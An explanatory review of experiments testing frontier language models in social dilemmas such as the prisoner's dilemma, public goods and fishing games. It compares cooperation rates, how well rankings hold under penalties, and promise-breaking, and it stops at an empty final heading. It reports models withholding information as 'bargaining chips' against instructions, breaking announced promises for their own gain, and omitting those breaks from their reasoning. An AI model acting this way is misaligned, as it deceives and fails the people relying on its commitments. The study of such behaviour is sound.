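# How frontier language models differ in cooperation and honesty, and whether those differences last under managers, penalties and oversight

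## Social dilemmas, baselines and institutions

A social dilemma is a situation in which each participant gains by not cooperating, yet all do better if all cooperate. Paying taxes, sharing a fishery and working in a team are examples, and social scientists have studied such dilemmas in laboratory games since the 1950s. More recently, researchers have tested large language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, in the same games. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) measured cooperation rates from 1.5% for one model to 71.5% for another.

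Those figures describe models that nobody supervises. A model working in a company would normally be subject to rules, and a person or another program might see what it did, fine it, or remove it from the job. Experiments can test whether the model that shares most freely when nothing compels it to also behaves best under such rules. Describing those experiments first requires defining some terms.

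### How a language model plays a game

A model plays by exchanging text with a program. Affonso's program sends a prompt in three blocks: the rules, with the payoffs and the number of rounds; the history of the rounds so far; and a question asking for this round's choice. The program reads the choice from the reply, works out the payoffs, adds the round to the history and sends the longer prompt. The model keeps no memory between calls, so the history block is its only information about its partner. The program labels the two options with neutral letters such as J and F and shuffles their order every round, because a model might otherwise pick an option because it came first or was named "cooperate".

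Group games work the same way, with one call per agent per round. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026) ask for replies in labelled, machine-readable fields, with a number for the contribution and, where the experiment allows them, messages and a vote. Their prompt also tells each agent to "Maximize your own total earnings". This makes generous results harder to interpret, because a model that gives tokens away may be counting on the others to give in return or may not be following the instruction, and the contributions look the same in both cases.

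The agents in a group may all run on one model (a single-model group) or on different ones (a mixed group). In a single-model group, each copy responds to what the other copies did last round, so the score reflects the group's interactions as much as the model's own tendencies. Replies are also partly random, so researchers run the same game several times.

### The prisoner's dilemma

The simplest social dilemma has two players and two options. In the version that Affonso uses, and that Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, uses as well, the points are these, with the row player's first:

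| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Player defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose the two meet once. A player who defects gets 5 instead of 3 if the partner cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the partner defects. Defecting is therefore the better choice whatever the partner does, which makes it what game theorists call the dominant strategy. But if both players reason this way, they get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

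*The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma* (Gächter, Lee and colleagues, 2024) sets two conditions on the game's payoffs. First, exploiting a cooperator must earn the most (here 5 points), followed by cooperating together (3), defecting together (1) and being exploited (0). Second, twice the reward for cooperating together must exceed the sum of the exploiter's and the victim's payoffs (here 6 against 5). Otherwise, a pair could do at least as well by taking turns exploiting each other. Two of the variants in Affonso's set fail the second condition. One raises the top payoff to 6, so taking turns earns as much as steady cooperation. The other raises it to 7, so taking turns earns each player an average of 3.5 points a round, compared with 3 for steady cooperation. A middling cooperation rate in that variant therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the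 pair earned less than it would have by always cooperating.

Repeating the game changes the incentives. Tit-for-tat is a fixed program that cooperates first and then copies the other player's previous move. In a ten-round game against it, a player who always defects earns 5 points in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine, for a total of 14. Always cooperating earns 30, and cooperating for nine rounds then defecting in the tenth earns 32. A purely selfish player therefore has good reason to cooperate for most of the game, provided the partner reciprocates. However, the standard theory predicts no cooperation when both players know which round is the last. Both defect in round ten because nobody can retaliate afterwards. Cooperating in round nine then can't change what happens in round ten, so both defect in round nine too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Game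 theorists call this backward induction.

For this reason, cooperation rates from one-shot and repeated play measure different things. Only the one-shot rate excludes cooperation meant to influence later rounds. In a repeated game with a known end, the last round is the closest equivalent to one-shot play.

### The public goods game

With more than two players, most studies use the public goods game. Each of N agents receives an endowment of e tokens and pays some amount c into a common pool. The experimenter multiplies the pool by m and divides it equally among all the agents, whoever paid. Each agent's payoff for the round is

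payoff = (e − c) + m × (total contributions)/N

Seyedin and colleagues set N = 5, e = 20 and m = 1.6. If all five agents contribute everything, the pool of 100 becomes 160 and each gets 32. If none contributes, each keeps 20. If four contribute everything and one contributes nothing, the pool of 80 becomes 128 and each gets 25.6. The free-rider also keeps its original 20, so it ends with 45.6.

A token put into the pool becomes 1.6 tokens, and the contributor gets back a fifth of that, or 0.32. The contributor therefore loses 0.68, while the other four members gain 0.32 each. As long as the multiplier m is larger than 1 and smaller than the group size N, contributing helps the group but leaves the contributor worse off.

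Agents can give any amount, so "cooperation" needs a definition here, unlike in the prisoner's dilemma. Seyedin and colleagues count any contribution above zero as cooperative. If every member of a group gives one token, the cooperation rate is therefore 100%, but each member earns 20.6, barely more than if nobody had given anything. The rate has to be reported together with the amount contributed.

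### Baselines, institutions and three separate claims

Baseline behaviour is what a model does in a dilemma with no communication, manager, penalty or agreement. Models still face incentives at baseline, since most baselines are repeated games in which a model can respond to its partner's last move. An institution is a rule or role added to the dilemma that changes what agents can do, see, gain or lose. For example, Seyedin and colleagues add a manager who can fine or reward the other agents.

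Three claims about baselines and institutions are easy to run together:

- Models differ at baseline.
- Their order stays the same under an institution, so that the model which gives most without one also gives most with one.
- The institution changes everyone's level.

Differences between models, the stability of their ranking, and the effect of a penalty on average contributions are largely separate, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose models A, B and C contribute 2, 8 and 14 tokens at baseline. If a penalty moves them to 12, 16 and 19, every model contributes more and the order holds. If it moves them to 19, 16 and 12 instead, the average is the same but the order reverses, and anyone who chose C for its baseline has chosen the lowest contributor. Readers can't distinguish these cases if an experimenter reports only that penalties raise average contributions.

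The usual measure of the middle claim is a rank correlation, which shows how closely two orderings agree on a scale from −1 to 1. It is 1 for the first invented outcome and −1 for the second. But if a penalty is strong enough to push every model to 20 tokens, the baseline predicts nothing simply because the models are tied and there is no order to predict.

### The same question about people

Economists studied this problem in people well before language models existed. In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, published in the American Economic Review in 2000, Fehr and Gächter (1999) asked whether people would pay to punish free-riders and how the option to punish would affect contributions. Their 112 students played in groups of four with 20 tokens each, and every token put in the pool returned 0.4 tokens to each member. Everyone played ten rounds with punishment and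 ten without, and the order varied. "Partners" stayed in the same group throughout, while "Strangers" changed groups every round.

In the punishment rounds, each player saw what the other three had contributed and could then assign each of them up to ten points. Each point cut the target's earnings for the round by 10%. The first two points cost the punisher one token each and later ones cost more, up to a total of 30 tokens for all ten. A player who cares only about money would never assign points, and since everyone can foresee that, the option to punish should not have changed contributions.

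The option to punish raised average contributions from 3.7 to 11.5 tokens among strangers and from 7.5 to 17.0 among partners. Among partners, 53% of players gave nothing in the last round without punishment, while 82.5% gave all 20 tokens in the last round with it. When the punishment rounds came second, contributions jumped in the first of them, before anyone had been able to assign punishment points, so players were already responding to the prospect of punishment.

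All ten partner groups gave more with punishment than without, which is strong evidence that an institution can change how much everyone gives. The evidence on whether the groups keep their order is weaker. In the group averages that Fehr and Gächter print, the order held only loosely, with a rank correlation of about 0.4 between the two conditions. The group that gave most without punishment, 10.6 tokens, ranked eighth of the ten with it.

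Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran nearly the same experiment in 16 cities, and their results bear most directly on the question of order. Their 1,120 subjects were all undergraduates of similar age and background, playing for real money in fixed groups of four, again with 20 tokens and a return of 0.4. They played ten rounds under each condition. Punishment was simpler here: each point cost the punisher one token and took three from the target. (Seyedin and colleagues give their managers the same one-to-three rate but credit it to Fehr and Gächter, whose price list was different.)

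Without punishment the cities lay fairly close together, from 4.9 tokens in Melbourne to 11.5 in Copenhagen. With punishment they spread out, from 5.7 in Athens to 18.0 in Boston. Many also changed places:

| City | Without punishment (rank of 16) | With punishment (rank of 16) |
|---|---|---|
| Copenhagen | 11.5 (1st) | 17.7 (2nd) |
| Dnipropetrovsk | 10.6 (2nd) | 10.9 (12th) |
| Muscat | 10.0 (5th) | 9.9 (13th) |
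| Boston | 9.3 (joint 7th) | 18.0 (1st) |
| Nottingham | 6.9 (13th) | 15.0 (5th) |
| Athens | 6.4 (14th) | 5.7 (16th) |
| Melbourne | 4.9 (16th) | 14.1 (8th) |

Across all 16 cities, the rank correlation between the two conditions is about 0.31, which could easily arise by chance with so few cities. Someone choosing between Melbourne and Dnipropetrovsk by their baselines would have picked the city that contributed less under punishment. Punishment still raised the average across cities from 8.6 tokens to 12.9, although Herrmann and colleagues found no significant change in five cities.

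The proposed explanation is antisocial punishment, which means punishing people who gave as much as the punisher or more. It was rare in some cities, but in others players punished generous members about as hard as free-riders. Revenge for earlier punishment was one likely motive. The more antisocial punishment a city had, the less its players contributed (a rank correlation of −0.90). It was also harsher in societies with a weak rule of law and weak norms against behavior like tax evasion and fare-dodging.

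A baseline could not have revealed this directly, because its players cannot punish anyone. An institution adds new actions, and how a subject uses them may have little to do with how much that subject gives when giving is the only choice. This seems the best reason to doubt that a baseline ranking of language models will hold once an institution is added, though it is only an argument by analogy. These were people punishing their equals, whereas some of the experiments with models gave the power to a single manager.

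### Human cooperation rates as a yardstick

Studies of language models often compare the models' scores with a human baseline. Affonso cites about 37% cooperation in one-shot prisoner's dilemmas and contributions of 37.7% of the endowment in public goods games, both from analyses that pool many experiments. The prisoner's dilemma figure comes from *Risk and Temptation* (Mengel, 2018), which pooled 96 studies with more than 3,500 participants.

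Cooperation varies widely around these averages. In Fehr and Gächter's experiment without punishment, partners gave 7.5 of 20 tokens, almost exactly the pooled 37.7%, but strangers gave half as much. Payoffs also affect cooperation, although researchers disagree about which ones matter. Mengel found that the risk of cooperating alone best explained the differences in cooperation between one-shot games. Gächter and colleagues reanalysed the data using only the games that meet both conditions for a prisoner's dilemma, and found no significant effect of risk. In their own three experiments, with 1,993 participants, people consistently cooperated more when mutual cooperation paid much better than mutual defection.

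Contributions also tend to fall over time. Fehr and Gächter cite a survey of 12 public goods experiments in which people first gave 40 to 60% of their endowment, but 73% gave nothing in the final round. *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding* (Fischbacher and Gächter, 2009) attributes the decline to imperfect conditional cooperation, meaning that many people give if others do, but slightly less than the others, so contributions shrink over the rounds.

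Affonso compares the models' scores with a human figure of 37%, but that figure comes from one-shot play, while most of the models' games lasted ten rounds. The fairer comparison among Affonso's figures is the last round of a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a known end, where human cooperation typically settles between 10 and 20%. Bin Tareaf's tests of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, show how much the choice of round matters. In a public goods game, 8 of 11 models contributed about as much as people do in the first round, but none did by the end.

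## Baseline cooperation in 25 models and 38 games

Affonso's range of 1.5% to 71.5% comes from ten of the study's 38 games. The study appeared in April 2026 and covers 25 models from seven developers: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek, Meta, Mistral and Alibaba. Most of the 38 games lasted ten rounds. Affonso used no system prompt, the standing instructions that companies usually put ahead of a conversation.

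Models from different developers behaved almost identically in coordination games but very differently in cooperation games. In one coordination game, two players earn 10 and 7 points if both pick the first option, 7 and 10 if both pick the second, and nothing if they pick different ones. Another group of games tests what Affonso calls strategic depth. In one of these, each player names a number from 0 to 100 and the number closest to two thirds of the average wins, so a player has to guess what the others will name, what they expect others to name, and so on. The coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation across models divided by their mean, is 0.06 for coordination and 0.11 for strategic depth. For cooperation, it is about 0.5, calculated from the rates Affonso reports.

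Affonso attributes the agreement to the mathematical and logical text that all developers train on, and the disagreement to later training stages, where each developer shapes its models' behavior differently. That is plausible, but the study observed only finished models, so it can't separate the effects of the earlier and later training.

The ten cooperation games also differ from one another, so a cooperation rate of 71.5% is a rough average over unlike games. Four are prisoner's dilemmas and three are public goods games. The other three involve a restaurant bill that the diners split equally, a bar worth visiting only when it isn't crowded, and a shared stock of 100 units. In the shared-stock game, players keep what they take unless they take more than 70 between them, in which case everyone gets nothing. As Affonso describes it, this isn't a social dilemma, because the group does best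 by taking exactly 70 and selfish players would aim for the same total. In the bar game, neither going nor staying at home is clearly the cooperative choice. The cooperation rate is the share of rounds in which a model took the cooperative action, but this definition doesn't specify how large a contribution to a public good has to be to count.

### Responses to a partner's last move

Affonso also calculated how often each model cooperated after its partner cooperated and after its partner defected. The table gives these rates for seven models, with their overall averages and their play in the last two rounds, all as percentages.

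| Model | Average | After cooperation | After defection | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5 | 92.8 | 4.5 | 55.6 | 56.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.9 | 91.7 | 4.1 | 58.9 | 58.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.0 | 88.7 | 8.8 | 60.9 | 32.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.2 | 77.5 | 2.8 | 54.1 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 53.7 | 72.2 | 1.5 | 47.1 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.7 | 62.8 | 0.4 | 30.4 | 0.0 |
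| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5 | 2.1 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 0.5 |

Claude Opus 4.6 played something close to tit-for-tat. It cooperated in the first round of every game and almost always returned cooperation, but it rarely cooperated with a partner that had just defected. Its average was high because its partners often cooperated. GPT-5 Nano's choices hardly depended on what its partner did.

Affonso sorts the models into types, including "strict reciprocators" such as Opus 4.6 and "grudge-holders" such as Gemini 3 Pro. Grudge-holders are those that cooperate less than 3% of the time after a defection. The difference between the two types can be small. Opus 4.6 cooperated on about 8 of the 179 occasions when its partner had just defected, and Gemini 3 Pro on about 5 of 181. GPT-4.1 also falls below 3%, but Affonso lists it as a strict reciprocator.

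Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, cooperated more often after a defection (22.2%) than after cooperation (14.3%). Affonso treats this as a distinct type that an opponent could exploit, but it seems at least as likely to be an artefact of the set-up. In these games, the letter for cooperation can change between rounds, so a model that followed letters without rereading the rules would look erratic. In *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) kept the letters fixed, and the same model always cooperated after mutual cooperation.

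### The last round

The models know that round ten is the last, so a partner can't retaliate afterward. Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro cooperated at almost the same rate in round nine, but in round ten Opus 4.6 cooperated in 41 of its 72 games and Gemini 3 Pro in none of its 61. Overall averages can hide such differences even between models from the same developer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 are two points apart overall but 27 points apart in the last round. In the summary, Affonso reports 57% cooperation in the final round for Anthropic's frontier models, but that figure is correct for only three of the four.

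The difference matters to the other player. In the standard ten-round prisoner's dilemma, two players that always cooperate get 30 points each. If one defects only in the last round while the other keeps cooperating, the defector gets 32 and the other gets 27. This loss is small, but in a real transaction the last step may be a final payment that makes up most of the money.

Affonso interprets the Claude pattern as "terminal-value cooperation", meaning that the model values cooperation for its own sake, and the Gemini pattern as strategic. The models' written reasoning gives this some support. Opus 4.6 used the word "fairness" 4.7 times per 1,000 words, compared with 1.4 for Gemini 3 Pro and 0.2 for GPT-5 Nano. But a model that copied its partner's last move and ignored the number of rounds left would produce much the same cooperation figures as Opus 4.6.

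Pal and colleagues found similar behaviour but interpreted it the opposite way. They had five models, most of them older than Affonso's frontier models, play one another for exactly ten rounds. Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B cooperated in every round of every game, and only GPT-5 defected in the last. Pal and colleagues describe the other four as failing to make the better move. The choices alone don't show which interpretation is right. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-4.1 more clearly take the end of the game into account, since their cooperation collapses exactly in the last round.

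### Unequal opponents and missing trials

Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 Nano faced different opponents. Affonso tested nine frontier models, including Opus 4.6, only against fixed programs such as tit-for-tat, always-cooperate and always-defect, with one trial for each combination of game and opponent. The other 16 models, mostly cheaper ones such as GPT-5 Nano, played fixed programs, one another and copies of themselves, with five trials per combination. Because no frontier model played another, the study offers no evidence about how Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro would play against each other in round ten.

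The conditional rates allow a rough correction for partners' behaviour. After round one, Opus 4.6 made 72% of its decisions just after its partner had cooperated, compared with 50% for Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's cheaper model. If Haiku's partners had cooperated as often as Opus's, and Haiku had responded as it did in its own games, its cooperation rate after round one would have risen from about 37% to 51%, compared with 68% for Opus. Partners would then account for nearly half of the gap between the two models. This may overstate the partners' effect, because their behaviour depends partly on the model's own. Tit-for-tat, for example, cooperates only with players that cooperate.

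GPT-5 Nano's score barely changes under the same correction, because it cooperated only 2.1% of the time even after a cooperative move. The gap between the top and bottom of Affonso's list is therefore reliable. The order in the middle is much less reliable, as are comparisons between developers. Four of Anthropic's six entries were in the frontier group, compared with three of OpenAI's eight and two of Google's six. The Claude models took the first four places in the frontier group, but among the cheaper models Haiku 4.5 came fourth at 39.8%, behind Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-4o Mini and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash.

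The trial counts don't add up either. Affonso gives 54,560 trials for the cheaper group and about 3,300 for the frontier group, but a total of 51,906. The counts for individual models do sum to 51,906, with 47,969 in the cheaper group and 3,937 in the frontier group. Frontier models played between 56 and 90 cooperation games each, although one trial per combination should have given them all the same number. Most likely, many planned games never ran. If so, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with 56 games, may have missed opponents that Sonnet 4.6 met in its 90. The averages by developer are also inconsistent. Affonso prints 55.2% for Anthropic, but the rates of Anthropic's six entries average 60.2%. These errors are too small to explain a 70-point gap, but they make a difference of four or five points between two models unreliable.

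### Drift between versions

Cooperation changed a great deal from one version to the next. Among OpenAI's small models, it fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 38.5% for GPT-4.1 Mini and 6.3% for GPT-5 Mini. Affonso's headline fall, from 50.3% to 1.5%, compares GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Nano, which belongs to a still smaller line. That line also fell steeply, from 15.1% for GPT-4.1 Nano. Cooperation rose among Google's Flash models, from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 28.5% for 2.5 Flash and 56.8% for 3 Flash. All of these models were in the cheaper group, so different opponents are a less likely explanation for these changes.

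The trends towards less cooperation in OpenAI's models and more in Google's did not hold among the larger models. OpenAI's went from 53.7% for GPT-4.1 to 23.0% for GPT-5.3 and back up to 48.4% for GPT-5.4, while Google's fell from 56.2% for Gemini 3 Pro to 35.7% for 3.1 Pro. OpenAI has since released other models, including GPT Sol 5.6. In a different kind of test, *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026) describes that model as acting, in one condition, as if it were maximising the combined credits of itself and its counterpart.

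Step-by-step reasoning made far less difference than the model version. With reasoning turned on, Claude Haiku 4.5 went from 39.8% to 39.3% and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 28.5% to 26.5%.

Anthropic's larger models were the steadiest in these games, with four versions between 69.0% and 71.5%. Successive versions differed far more when reviewing scientific papers. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (November 2026) found that when the prompt gave an acceptance rate of about 30%, Claude Opus 4.6 accepted 92% of the papers and Opus 5.5 accepted 12%. Changes to the instructions or the surrounding software moved any one model's acceptance rate by at most 25 points, while the gap between versions stayed between 43 and 79 points.

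### Strategic personalities

Affonso calls the models' profiles "strategic personalities" and names the developer as the dominant predictor of cooperation. The drift between versions does not fit that description well. Affonso's printed rates for the 20 entries from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google imply that the developer accounts for about 36% of the variance in cooperation. The rest is variation among models from the same developer, and some of the 36% probably comes from the unequal opponents.

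Affonso also compared the vocabulary of the models' reasoning, using a silhouette score. The score runs from −1 to 1 and is positive when a model's vocabulary is closer to that of its developer's other models than to that of other developers' models. Anthropic's models averaged 0.48 and OpenAI's −0.60. So the Claude models have a recognisable style, but the cooperation rates of Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5 differ by 30 points even though they share that style.

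The idea that each developer's models have a fixed character predates Affonso's study. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, reported "strategic fingerprints" in repeated prisoner's dilemmas. OpenAI's model returned to cooperating 47% of the time after a partner had exploited it, and Google's did so 9% of the time, so they described the first as forgiving and the second as ruthless. In Affonso's data, GPT-4o Mini is still somewhat forgiving, cooperating after 18.3% of defections, but GPT-5.4 did so after only 4.8% and GPT-5 Nano after 1.0%. Because the fingerprint disappeared within a few releases, it describes individual models and is weak evidence about the company that made them.

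A second comparison across developers supports the same conclusion, although Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) puts more weight on the developer. In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, each of four models wrote 75 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma: 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral. The model then turned its strategies into computer programs, which played matches of 1,000 rounds. A simulation started with four agents of each attitude and repeatedly copied higher scorers more often than lower ones, until one attitude held all 12 places.

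With the plainest prompt, aggression took over in 2% of 500 runs for Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and in 14% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The two Google models thus differed more from each other than Gemini 2.5 Flash did from the Anthropic and OpenAI models. Cooperative strategies won 49% of runs for Sonnet 4.6, the same share as for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in an earlier study with the same procedure. This is consistent with the steadiness of the larger Claude models that Affonso tested.

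The printed results suggest that the prompt matters at least as much as the developer, which Zúñiga Bolívar concludes is the strongest correlate of the outcome. When eight of the 12 agents started out aggressive, aggressive strategies won 12% of runs for Sonnet 4.6 with the plain prompt and 59% after the model had criticised and rewritten its own strategies. No two models differed that much under the same prompt. Zúñiga Bolívar cautions that each model coded its own strategies, so differences in coding ability may look like differences in cooperation. The prompt also assigned the attitudes, so the experiment measured how a model writes an aggressive or a cooperative program on request, not what it does at baseline.

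The attitude a model is told to adopt can greatly change how much it cooperates. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.4 Mini's strategies for a public goods game cooperated 67% of the time under a "collective" instruction and 9% under a "selfish" one.

The evidence better supports a narrower claim, that one version of a model behaves somewhat consistently from one game to another. In *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, Za, Panos and Čuhel used five to ten scenarios to forecast how seven frontier models would behave in held-out scenarios. The forecasts explained about half of the variance on average, and 70% at best. A short test of the exact model version someone plans to use is therefore much more informative than the developer's name, though it still leaves a lot unexplained.

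### When helping costs nothing

A low score in a social dilemma may only mean that a model is playing for its own points. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, ruled out that explanation by letting agents help each other without losing anything. In their experiment, ten copies of one model hold different pieces of information, 100 in all. Each agent has two tasks at a time, and each task needs four pieces. Agents can request pieces, send pieces that others request, and submit finished tasks. A sender keeps its own copy of each piece, and a public directory lists who holds what. Every agent's prompt includes an instruction to cooperate and to maximise the whole group's revenue. A simple program that always requests, sends and submits completes 204 tasks in 20 rounds.

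Yadav and colleagues also ran versions in which the software made all the requests, so agents mainly had to send, and versions in which it answered all requests, so agents only had to ask and submit. In another version, they paid the sender $1,000 for each piece, a tenth of the value of a task. The table shows the tasks completed as a percentage of 204. The last column is calculated from the percentage changes they report.

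| Model | Unaided | Requests automated | Sending automated | With sharing bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9 | 99.1 | 89.2 | 80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7 | 90.7 | 80.3 | 62 |
| o3-mini | 50.4 | 17.2 | 92.1 | 60 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8 | 70.5 | 75.5 | 67 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 38.6 | 18.6 | 95.3 | 67 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5 | 86.4 | 25.6 | 33 |
| o3 | 16.9 | 15.2 | 94.9 | 49 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 5.8 | 30.1 | 14.4 | 7 |

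OpenAI's o3 completed 17% of the possible tasks, although it was one of the more capable models tested. It completed 95% when the software sent information for it, so it could handle the rest of the work. Yadav and colleagues found explicit talk of withholding or bargaining in 39.3% of o3's notes to itself, which may explain why it sent so little. They found none in the notes of Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4. In one note, o3 called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip", although the game has no market and withholding earns nothing. Across the eight models, general capability had almost no relation to the number of tasks completed (a rank correlation of 0.08).

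o3 and the weaker o3-mini are harder to compare than their unaided scores suggest. When the software made the requests, both did equally poorly. Yadav and colleagues attribute this to withheld or delayed information, but o3-mini had answered 94.6% of requests when working unaided. It is odd that it completed only a third as many tasks as it had unaided once its partners asked for everything they needed. Perhaps the volume of automatic requests disrupted its work, in which case its 17% score doesn't measure willingness to help. The case against o3 is stronger because its bargaining notes are consistent with its low score.

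The bonus changed o3's results more than any other model's, raising its completed tasks from 34 to about 100, while Sonnet 4 completed slightly fewer than before. The bonus counts as a small institution in this report, so the table gives a first look at whether a baseline ranking holds under one. The rank correlation between scores with and without the bonus is about 0.78, well above the 0.31 for Herrmann and colleagues' cities with and without punishment. Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed first and GPT-4.1 Mini last, but Sonnet 4 dropped from second to fourth, and GPT-5 Mini rose from fifth to tie for second with DeepSeek-R1. The bonus rewards what o3 and GPT-5 Mini had failed to do, and models that already sent freely had little to gain from it.

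## Public promises and how often models break them

The players in Affonso's games see one another's past moves but never announce what they intend to do. Business partners usually do, and a false announcement can harm anyone who relies on it. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how often nine models act against a public announcement. "Cheap talk" is game theorists' term for announcements that are free to make and not binding. On average, the models broke 56.6% of their promises, but they hadn't made those promises themselves, so the figure doesn't measure how often models break promises they choose to make.

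### How the experiment works

Shi and colleagues start by listing the combinations of announcements a game allows. In their three-agent fishing game, each agent catches 0 to 5 fish. If the total exceeds 9, the lake collapses and everyone gets nothing. In one combination, one agent announces a catch of 2 and the other two announce 4 each.

The program then presents that combination to a single model. The prompt gives the rules, states that the model publicly announced a catch of 2, and lists what the other agents announced. The model privately chooses its actual catch and gives a brief reason. No other agents actually play, and there is only one round. The program asks five times and takes the most common answer. If that answer differs from the announcement, Shi and colleagues count it as a lie.

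The experiment used pre-written announcements so that every model would face the same choices. Models that break these assigned promises are expected to break their own too, but Shi (2026) acknowledges in a master's thesis, *The Structure of Deception*, that this may not hold. The rules also instruct the model to maximise its final payout, and the prompt contains no statement that promises matter. The experiment therefore measures how much weight a model gives an assigned announcement against an instruction to earn as much as possible.

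Shi and colleagues sort broken promises into four kinds, according to who gains if everyone else does what they announced:

- A win-win one raises the agent's own payoff without making the group worse off.
- A selfish one raises the agent's payoff at the group's expense.
- An altruistic one helps the group without raising the agent's payoff.
- A sabotaging one helps neither.

The examples below use their payoffs for three agents. In the restaurant game, the diners split the bill. An expensive dish is worth 10 and costs 8, while a cheap one is worth 5 and costs 2.

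| Kind | Announcements | What the agent does | Own payoff | Each other agent's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win-win | Agent 2 fish, others 4 each | Catches 1 | 0 → 1 | 0 → 4 |
| Selfish | All cheap | Orders expensive | 3 → 6 | 3 → 1 |
| Altruistic | Agent expensive, others cheap | Orders cheap | 6 → 3 | 1 → 3 |
| Sabotaging | Agent 1 fish, others 4 each | Catches 2 | 1 → 0 | 4 → 0 |

In the win-win example, keeping the promise would destroy the lake. A high rate of broken promises is therefore not bad in itself.

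### Differences between models and games

The four middle columns of the next table, from Shi's thesis, show how often each model broke a promise in each way when the game offered the chance. The last column, calculated from the published counts, shows the share of broken promises that the model did not acknowledge in its reasoning. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Promises broken | Win-win | Selfish | Altruistic | Sabotaging | Break not acknowledged |
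|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 68.2 | 95 | 54 | 22 | 12 | 42 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 66.7 | 96 | 54 | 21 | 7 | 85 |
| GPT-5 | 63.9 | 91 | 54 | 21 | 4 | 47 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 58.9 | 67 | 22 | 49 | 34 | 47 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 56.6 | 68 | 34 | 21 | 38 | 29 |
| Qwen3-235B | 56.6 | 53 | 52 | 25 | 26 | 21 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 55.5 | 82 | 44 | 21 | 5 | 89 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 54.0 | 68 | 20 | 42 | 22 | 56 |
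| Qwen3-30B | 29.4 | 36 | 10 | 28 | 25 | 70 |

Shi and colleagues don't report how often a model would break its promises by chance. The assigned announcements cover every option equally, so a model that ignored its own announcement would break 50% of its promises in the three games with two options and 83% in the three games with six options, or 66.7% overall. GPT-5 Mini scored exactly 66.7% at all three group sizes, and GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash came within three percentage points of it. The announcement seems to have made almost no difference to these three models. It had a modest effect on most of the others.

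Only Qwen3-30B kept most of its promises, including every one in the public goods game. It may have done so by repeating the number in the prompt when the arithmetic was hard, rather than out of honesty, since it also took only 36% of its chances to do better without making anyone else worse off.

Shi and colleagues conclude that most models are more willing to break a promise harmlessly (73% of opportunities on average) than selfishly (38%). This gap is misleading for several models. GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-235B ordered the expensive dish every time they had promised the cheap one, and they gave less than promised in almost every public goods scenario where they had promised anything. Their rates of selfish promise-breaking are only a little above 50% because the average includes games where a selfish option existed but a harmless one had a higher payoff.

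In the restaurant game, Llama 3.3 70B broke more promises than GPT-5 but did far less harm to its fellow diners. Whenever it promised to order the expensive dish, it ordered the cheap one instead, and it kept most of its promises to order the cheap dish.

These rates also don't follow the cooperation rates that Affonso measured without promises. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 Nano were near opposite ends of Affonso's ranking, but here they are about one percentage point apart.

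The games differ as much as most of the models do. The averages below cover all nine models in groups of three to five.

| Game | Choice | Promises broken (%) | If models ignored their announcements (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteer | Volunteer for 0 points, or decline and get 1 if someone else volunteers and −5 if nobody does | 37 | 50 |
| Restaurant | Cheap or expensive dish | 51 | 50 |
| Bar | Go, for 10 points if fewer than half go and −5 otherwise, or stay home for 0 | 67 | 50 |
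| Public goods | Contribute 0–5 tokens | 55 | 83 |
| Effort | Effort of 0–5, with a reward set by the lowest effort in the group | 61 | 83 |
| Fishing | Catch 0–5 fish | 68 | 83 |

The bar game is the only game in which models contradicted their announcements more often than chance would produce. With three or four agents, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the opposite of what it had announced in every scenario, and half of those reversals left it worse off. Payoff-seeking can't explain this pattern, and Shi and colleagues don't offer another explanation.

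### Broken promises that the reasoning never mentions

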